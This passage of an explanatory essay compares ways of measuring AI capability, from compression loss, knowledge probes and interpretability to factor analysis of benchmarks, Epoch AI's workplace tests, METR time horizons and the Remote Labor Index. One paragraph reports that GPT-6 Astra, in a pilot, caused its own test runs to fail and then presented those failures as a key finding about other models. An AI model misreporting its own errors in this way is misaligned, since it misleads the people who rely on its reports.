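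Parameter counts can also be ambiguous, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so either number could be called its size. Context length is the amount of text a model can accept, and it doesn't measure how well the model uses that text. Tan and colleagues gave three models of similar size the same long scientific papers. From the beginning to the end of the papers, the compression rate improved by 1.8 percentage points for Falcon-H1-7B and by 1.3 for RWKV7-G1J-7.2B.

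### Prediction loss and benchmark scores

Developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text or, equivalently, how many bits it needs to encode each token. Measuring loss requires no questions or answer key, and testers can use new text each time to reduce the risk that the model has memorised the text. Researchers have therefore asked whether loss could replace benchmarks.

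*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 31 models compressed text with their average scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation between compressed size and score was −0.93, so the two shared about 86% of their variation. The text came from web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, to match the subjects of the benchmarks. The correlation was much weaker when the subjects did not match, for example between mathematics scores and the compression of web pages. Anyone measuring intelligence by compression therefore still has to decide which abilities matter and choose suitable text.

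Tan and colleagues found a similar relation in their 80 models. The rank correlation between compression of technical text and accuracy on MMLU was −0.884. Both studies included small and large models, and large ones tend to do better at both tasks. The correlations could therefore be high even if compression revealed little about which of two equally large models was better.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides a stricter test by comparing models of the same family and size, trained on the same amount of text, that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but some did worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve relating loss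 to task performance. Both results can be right, because a curve that fits a wide range of models well can still rank two closely matched models in the wrong order. Averages may also hide irregular tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow.

The relation may not be a straight line either. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they repeated the 2024 comparison with newer programming models. Some of these models struggled to give answers in a usable format. After a little extra training on format, the number of empty answers from one model, StarCoder2-3B, fell from 136 to 1. With this training and a wider range of programming tasks, compression correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. Poor elicitation therefore at least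 partly explains why the researchers found no clear correlation at first. But they chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so that choice should be tested on other data.

Loss is a score on the task of predicting text, so it belongs in a vector of performance, even though testers calculate it from probabilities rather than finished answers. It also works only for base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. That training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, so its loss on ordinary text is no longer a fair measure.

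*Information Capacity* (2025) compares compression with the computing it requires, and finds that small and large models from the same series get similar values. Like Freeman's ratio of performance to cost, this comparison measures efficiency, so it would rate a small model about equal to a much more capable one from the same series.

### Facts that a model holds but does not express

A more direct approach is to look for knowledge in a model's internal states, the numbers it calculates while processing text. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark them all.

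The study measures knowledge with K, the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a scoring method gives the right answer the higher score. In one example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The study shows two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order | K |
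|---|---|---|
| The model's probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The model's probability of calling the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| A probe of the model's internal states | 8 of 8 | 1 |

A probe is a simple program that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal states. Across all the questions, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method, a relative increase such as from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

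This knowledge was hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure the correct answer was among them, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

The probe still relied on performance, because it learned from other questions whose answers the researchers had already marked. They mostly used questions that the model could answer correctly, to be fairly sure that it had the relevant knowledge. The study compared the probe with only three external methods, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

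Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), including three of the same researchers, took up that possibility in a later study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without examining the models' internals. Outsiders cannot inspect the leading commercial models, and the researchers consider it an open question whether internal methods reliably show that a model has stored a fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the source. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without that passage. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

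GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without extended reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

The definitions account for some of this gap. A model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but all four for it to count as known. If it had a 95% chance of passing each test independently, 99.75% of facts would count as stored and only 81% as known, even though the tests were equally hard. But there was other evidence of a problem with recall. Models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could choose it from a list.

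### Finding the procedure behind a skill

A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not how the model uses it. Other researchers try to identify the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour and work out what steps those parts carry out. Freiesleben cites studies that found mechanisms connected with places such as Paris, objects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and operations such as addition.

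Suppose researchers think that one part of a model works out the last digit of a sum and another part estimates its size. If they are right, disabling the first part should make the model answer 47 + 36 with a number close to 83 but often with the wrong last digit. If this happens with many sums the researchers have not used before, they have good evidence that the model calculates its answers. A test score could not establish this, because a machine like Block's, which looks up stored answers, would get the same score.

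This would still be evidence only about addition. To assess reasoning in the same way, researchers would need to understand many procedures and how the model chooses and combines them. Counting the procedures would not be enough, because a model with a few general methods might solve more problems than one with a thousand narrow ones. Freiesleben considers the existing results fragmentary and thinks they will support claims about a capacity such as reasoning only if researchers find robust links between internal structures and complex behaviour.

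### Whether internal measures can correct the tests

The main objection to measuring intelligence by a system's internal properties is that nobody knows which properties matter until they have compared them with performance. Psychologists are interested in brain volume because it correlates with test scores, and when the two conflict, they trust the scores. For example, men and women differ substantially in average brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain compensate for the difference in size, not that the tests are wrong.

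The same is true of machines. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a loss of 5.16 for a version of GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3. These numbers alone do not show whether the improvement is large or small, so the paper fits a curve that relates loss to MMLU scores. The coordinates in the NIST vector of intelligence would have to be related to performance in the same way. An internal property becomes a measure of intelligence only after someone has checked it against performance.

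A theory of how models solve problems might begin with benchmark results and eventually show which of them are misleading. Something similar happened with temperature. Scientists first checked thermometers against sensations of hot and cold, but people now trust thermometers over those sensations, and the theory of heat helped physicists explain why particular thermometers gave wrong readings.

Huang and colleagues provide a modest example of using models' probabilities to judge whether a test score can be trusted. Three Qwen models scored higher on mathematics benchmarks than their compression of mathematics papers would predict. These models also gave unusually high probabilities to the wording of benchmark questions, which suggested that they had seen some of the questions in training. The researchers therefore excluded the three models when they calculated the correlation for mathematics.

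The probe for hidden knowledge makes a bolder correction to performance, because it credits a model with an answer that the model never gives. Researchers have reason to believe the probe because it works on questions where they can check it. But its result also implies that some other prompt, context or training should bring the answer out. If nothing ever does, the probe may be wrong.

For an ability as broad as reasoning, research on mechanisms has not yet built a record of successful predictions comparable to the one the theory of heat had. So for now, researchers have much more reason to use performance to correct internal measures than the reverse.

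## Choosing a metric: which one predicts performance on new work

People who test a system usually want to know how it will perform on new work. They can therefore compare a vector of performance (VP) with a vector of intelligence (VI) by how well each predicts that performance.

Suppose a law firm is choosing between two systems. System X succeeds at 90% of letters and 50% of contract checks, while system Y succeeds at 70% of both. On an even mix of the two tasks, both average 0.70. But contract checks make up 80% of the firm's work, so it should expect

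X: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
Y: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.70

To find this out, the firm needs a profile of each system, since their averages are equal, and it needs to know which kind of task each new job is. If it could always tell, it could give the letters to X and the contracts to Y, and expect a success rate of 0.74. If it sorted only three quarters of the jobs correctly, the rate would be 0.69, slightly worse than giving everything to Y. To do better than Y alone, the firm would have to sort more than 80% of the jobs correctly.

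A VP with two entries is enough here because every job is either a letter or a contract check. But if a client asks for a plan for negotiating a merger, which neither system has attempted, the VP has no entry for it. A VI might help if, for example, it showed that X does badly on contracts because it loses track of details in long documents. The plan also depends on such details, so the firm would choose Y. As Davis argued at NIST, a difference in VI amounts to a prediction of this kind, which the firm can check by trying both systems.

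### Whether work benchmarks measure something separate

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that a general index misses. The data, as of July 6, 2026, came from a public leaderboard where one company, Artificial Analysis, runs every test under the same conditions. Zhu kept 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

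Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. The other eight are academic and cover science questions, broad knowledge, scientific programming, physics, long documents and following instructions. All twelve correlate positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

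Zhu used two tests and fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, keeping only factors that accounted for more variation than a limit set by random data. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variation. The largest component of the real scores accounted for 9.53 units, above its limit of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its limit of 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor. By this test, the economic benchmarks do not measure anything separate, and the result was the same after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

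When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But two tests outside that group, a hard programming test and a test of broad knowledge, loaded on it more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks did, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for the factor.

To test prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven, fitting each prediction to four fifths of the models and checking it on the rest. The average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors summarising them explained 81%. The table shows how much the three factors reduced the squared error, on a scale where each benchmark's total variance is 1.

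| Hidden benchmark | What a system does | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Produces professional work that judges compare with a rival's | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Completes tasks by typing commands to a computer | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | Carries out banking requests that must comply with written policies | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
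| τ²-Bench | Uses software tools while talking to a simulated customer | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

The average reduction of 0.037 removes about a sixth of the error that the single index leaves.

The two tests give different results because they set different standards. The second component accounts for 0.91 units, about 8% of all the variation. That is too little to distinguish from chance with the structural rule in 96 models, but it can still improve predictions slightly. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than an average did, by 0.048, so the gain was not specific to economic benchmarks. Zhu concludes that the twelve benchmarks contain more information than one number can convey, and that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test it passed.

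The predictive advantage of three factors holds for linear regression, but with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors made predictions much worse, raising the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu's plan had not specified a method. Linear methods predicted better overall, which is a good reason to prefer them, but the advantage of three factors is less secure than the narrow interval suggests.

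The study also cannot settle the choice between VP and VI. Zhu calculated the factors from the eleven scores, so the factors add no information to the scores. A fairer comparison would have included a prediction from the eleven separate scores, which are the actual VP. Estimating a factor doesn't guarantee a better prediction. The first of the three factors alone explained only 11% of the variation, far less than the plain average did.

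This method also needs scores from dozens of models on the benchmark it predicts, and no such scores exist for a job that no model has tried. ADeLe's ratings of what each question demands are more useful for such a job, since they predicted results on new benchmarks. Even with plenty of data, predictions for individual models can be well off. The three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores, but one version of Grok 4.3 scored more than a standard deviation above its predicted score.

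### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A benchmark score predicts another benchmark score more easily than it predicts success in a job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho proposed testing AI on tasks people do at work and repeating the test as models improve. When Ho tried this in February 2026, the models failed every task.

Epoch AI then extended the test to other people's jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items on the grading lists.

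Hong published another round in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch AI's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Two models with the same index value have the same expected score on every benchmark in the index, so the index gave no reason to expect this gap. The case resembles that of X and Y, with the tasks at Epoch AI as the new mix of work. Some of the gap may be luck. If the difference between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 points would be a little more than twice that.

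Another test of professional work puts the same two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they call it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch AI therefore doesn't extend to all real work, and employers whose work differs from Epoch AI's can't assume they would see the same gap.

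The percentages also need careful reading, because a model can meet most of the requirements and almost never produce work that needs no correction. If a task has ten items on its grading list and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time at 65% per item, and about 14% of the time at 82%. These figures are only a rough guide, since a model that misunderstands a task tends to miss several items together.

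Hong and colleagues add that the items a model meets may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who accepted the report because it met most of the items would have accepted a false conclusion.

The test also understates progress in one respect. The team dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the team keeps removing tasks that models master, the average will stay low even as models take over more of the work.

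### Measures that stay close to performance

GDPval, which OpenAI created, covers work from many professions. On the leaderboard Zhu used, judges compare two models' outputs for the same task, and the results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. The usual formula gives the chance that judges will prefer model A to model B:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads B by 200 Elo points, judges should prefer A's work about 76% of the time. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the rival's rating in place of the question's difficulty, so even a measure based on finished work uses a latent variable. The rating is also relative, so A could win three quarters of the comparisons even if a client would reject both A's and B's work.

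To calculate its time horizon, which is in hours of human work, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple version of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. If h is four hours, the model should succeed at 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. For 99% success, the tasks could take a person no more than about two and a half minutes. A four-hour horizon is therefore no reason to leave a model alone with four hours of work.

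The horizon also combines tasks that take the same time but require different skills. X and Y would have the same horizon on an even mix of letters and contract checks if longer tasks lowered their success rates in the same way. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, so the horizon may be a poor guide to how a model would do as a designer or a lawyer.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the decision a client has to make. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the index's main measure, the automation rate, as the share of freelance projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out. By mid-2026, the rate was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better software around the models accounts for an unknown part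 of the increase.

An automation rate of 15.8% is an average across different kinds of projects, so the chance of success on any given project may be higher or lower. Scale AI reported that most successes in the first results were creative projects such as sound effects and logos, while the systems failed at complex editing and at briefs with many exact steps. A client who needs architectural drawings would learn more from the results for architecture alone, even though they cover fewer projects.

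Tests of longer projects are harder still. AA-Briefcase gives models weeks of emails, meeting transcripts and data files to work through. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half. These results are for mid-2026 models, and later models have probably improved.

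A test of real work depends on someone's choice of jobs. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and favour fields where the most advanced models will matter most. Both approaches are reasonable for different purposes, but neither will produce the mix of jobs at a particular employer. Most such tests also supply the documents and instructions that an employee would have to find. In a February 2026 report listed on the Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concluded that progress on these benchmarks will correlate with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can fully automate a job.

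### The case for measuring generality

If tests of work are informative, evaluators might not need the idea of intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality instead. They identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence and accept only the first: generality (a good system should do well across many tasks), stability (some fixed set of tasks represents what matters) and realism (intelligence is a real property that explains success).

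They define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from an environment Q, which specifies how often each task comes up:

E(M) = average of f_M(t) for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t. For the law firm, Q is 20% letters and 80% contract checks, so X's generality is 0.58 and Y's is 0.70. Q can match the work people want done, whereas the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula depend on simplicity.

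Realism adds a hidden list of values, I(M), and a function g_t for each task that converts the list into performance. Dhar and colleagues consider this unnecessary. They show that models' scores on ARC-AGI do not track their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They also imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but no finite list of qualities can satisfy the conflicting demands of the sports.

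This story shows that an engineer can aim for generality without believing in a hidden property, but not that no such property exists, because the third engineer's failure is an assumption of the story. We would need data to tell whether a few qualities can predict success in several sports. The comparison with LMArena is evidence, but it covers only one family of puzzles and one measure of popularity. On Zhu's leaderboard, scores on academic tests were closely related to scores on tests of paid work.

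One system might fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, with the same average. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot a model's success rate ψ against difficulty h, and define a second measure of generality as Γ = 1/S, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. A small S means that the successes are close together on the difficulty scale.

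Γ can be lower for a better model. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder. S² is 8/12 for the first and 1,000/12 for the second, so Γ is about 1.22 for the first and 0.11 for the second. The first model counts as about eleven times as general, although the second can solve everything the first can and much more. Γ is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of how much a model can do.

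Dhar and colleagues extend a result from learning theory to show that evaluating n tasks tightens the guarantee about future performance by a factor of about √n, so 25 tasks give a guarantee about five times as tight as one task. The best reply is that the guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside Q, because it holds only if future tasks come from the same environment as the evaluated ones. The negotiation plan came from a different environment, so evaluating a thousand more letters and contract checks would not make the guarantee apply to it.

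Realism, stated as a testable model, offers a way to predict results on such tasks before anyone runs them. Researchers would have to estimate I(M) from other tasks and work out g_t from a description of each new one. I(M) may be a list of several values, and none of them has to be "intelligence itself". Dhar and colleagues also rely on an inferred quantity when they arrange tasks by difficulty, because someone has to estimate the difficulty. Their argument is strong for anyone who can sample the work in advance, but for anyone who can't, a capacity is worth estimating to the extent that it improves predictions.

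### Which vector to use

A buyer with a fixed job should use a VP built from that job. The law firm could give each system 50 past jobs, with each type in its usual proportion, and record the success rate, cost and time. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error would be about 6 points, so the test would detect large differences but not small ones. Costs can differ far more than quality. Artificial Analysis reports that an AA-Briefcase task cost more than $31 on average with Claude Fable 5 and about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The buyer also has to decide whether to give credit for partly finished jobs, which have some value if someone will correct the work. The main risk is that the job changes and the firm goes on trusting the old results.

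A developer choosing components needs both vectors. The ability profile can first narrow the choice, for example by ruling out models that lose track of long documents. The developer should then build the whole system with each remaining candidate and measure its VP, because a component's results depend on the software around it. The developer's likely mistake is to trust an ability's label. Scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" often rank models similarly, so the component with the best reasoning score may just be the best in general, and cost more than the job requires. A developer who combines several models, as the law firm might combine X and Y, also has to test how accurately the system sorts the tasks.

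An index such as Epoch AI's suits forecasters best, even though it reduces the VI to one number, because they have to compare models from different years and no single list of tasks stays useful for long enough. Forecasters who use an index can make two mistakes. One is to assume that a trend will continue. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2's record score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The other is to assume that the index and useful work rise together. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher index value than GPT-6 Astra, but both scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but a forecaster interested in jobs should also track a measure like the automation rate.

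A regulator concerned with untested uses has the strongest reason to want a VI, because a VP covers only what someone has tried, and the regulator may need to act before anyone tries the dangerous use. Averages are also less relevant here, because rare successes become likely over many attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at a harmful task and people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Estimated abilities are least reliable for such rare successes, because the test data contain few of them. An estimate that is too low may lead the regulator to permit a dangerous use, particularly if the testers did not draw out what the model could do, while one that is too high may lead to a ban on a use in which the model would have failed or done no harm. It is safer to use the estimates to decide which uses to test next, and to restrict the most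 dangerous ones until those results are in.
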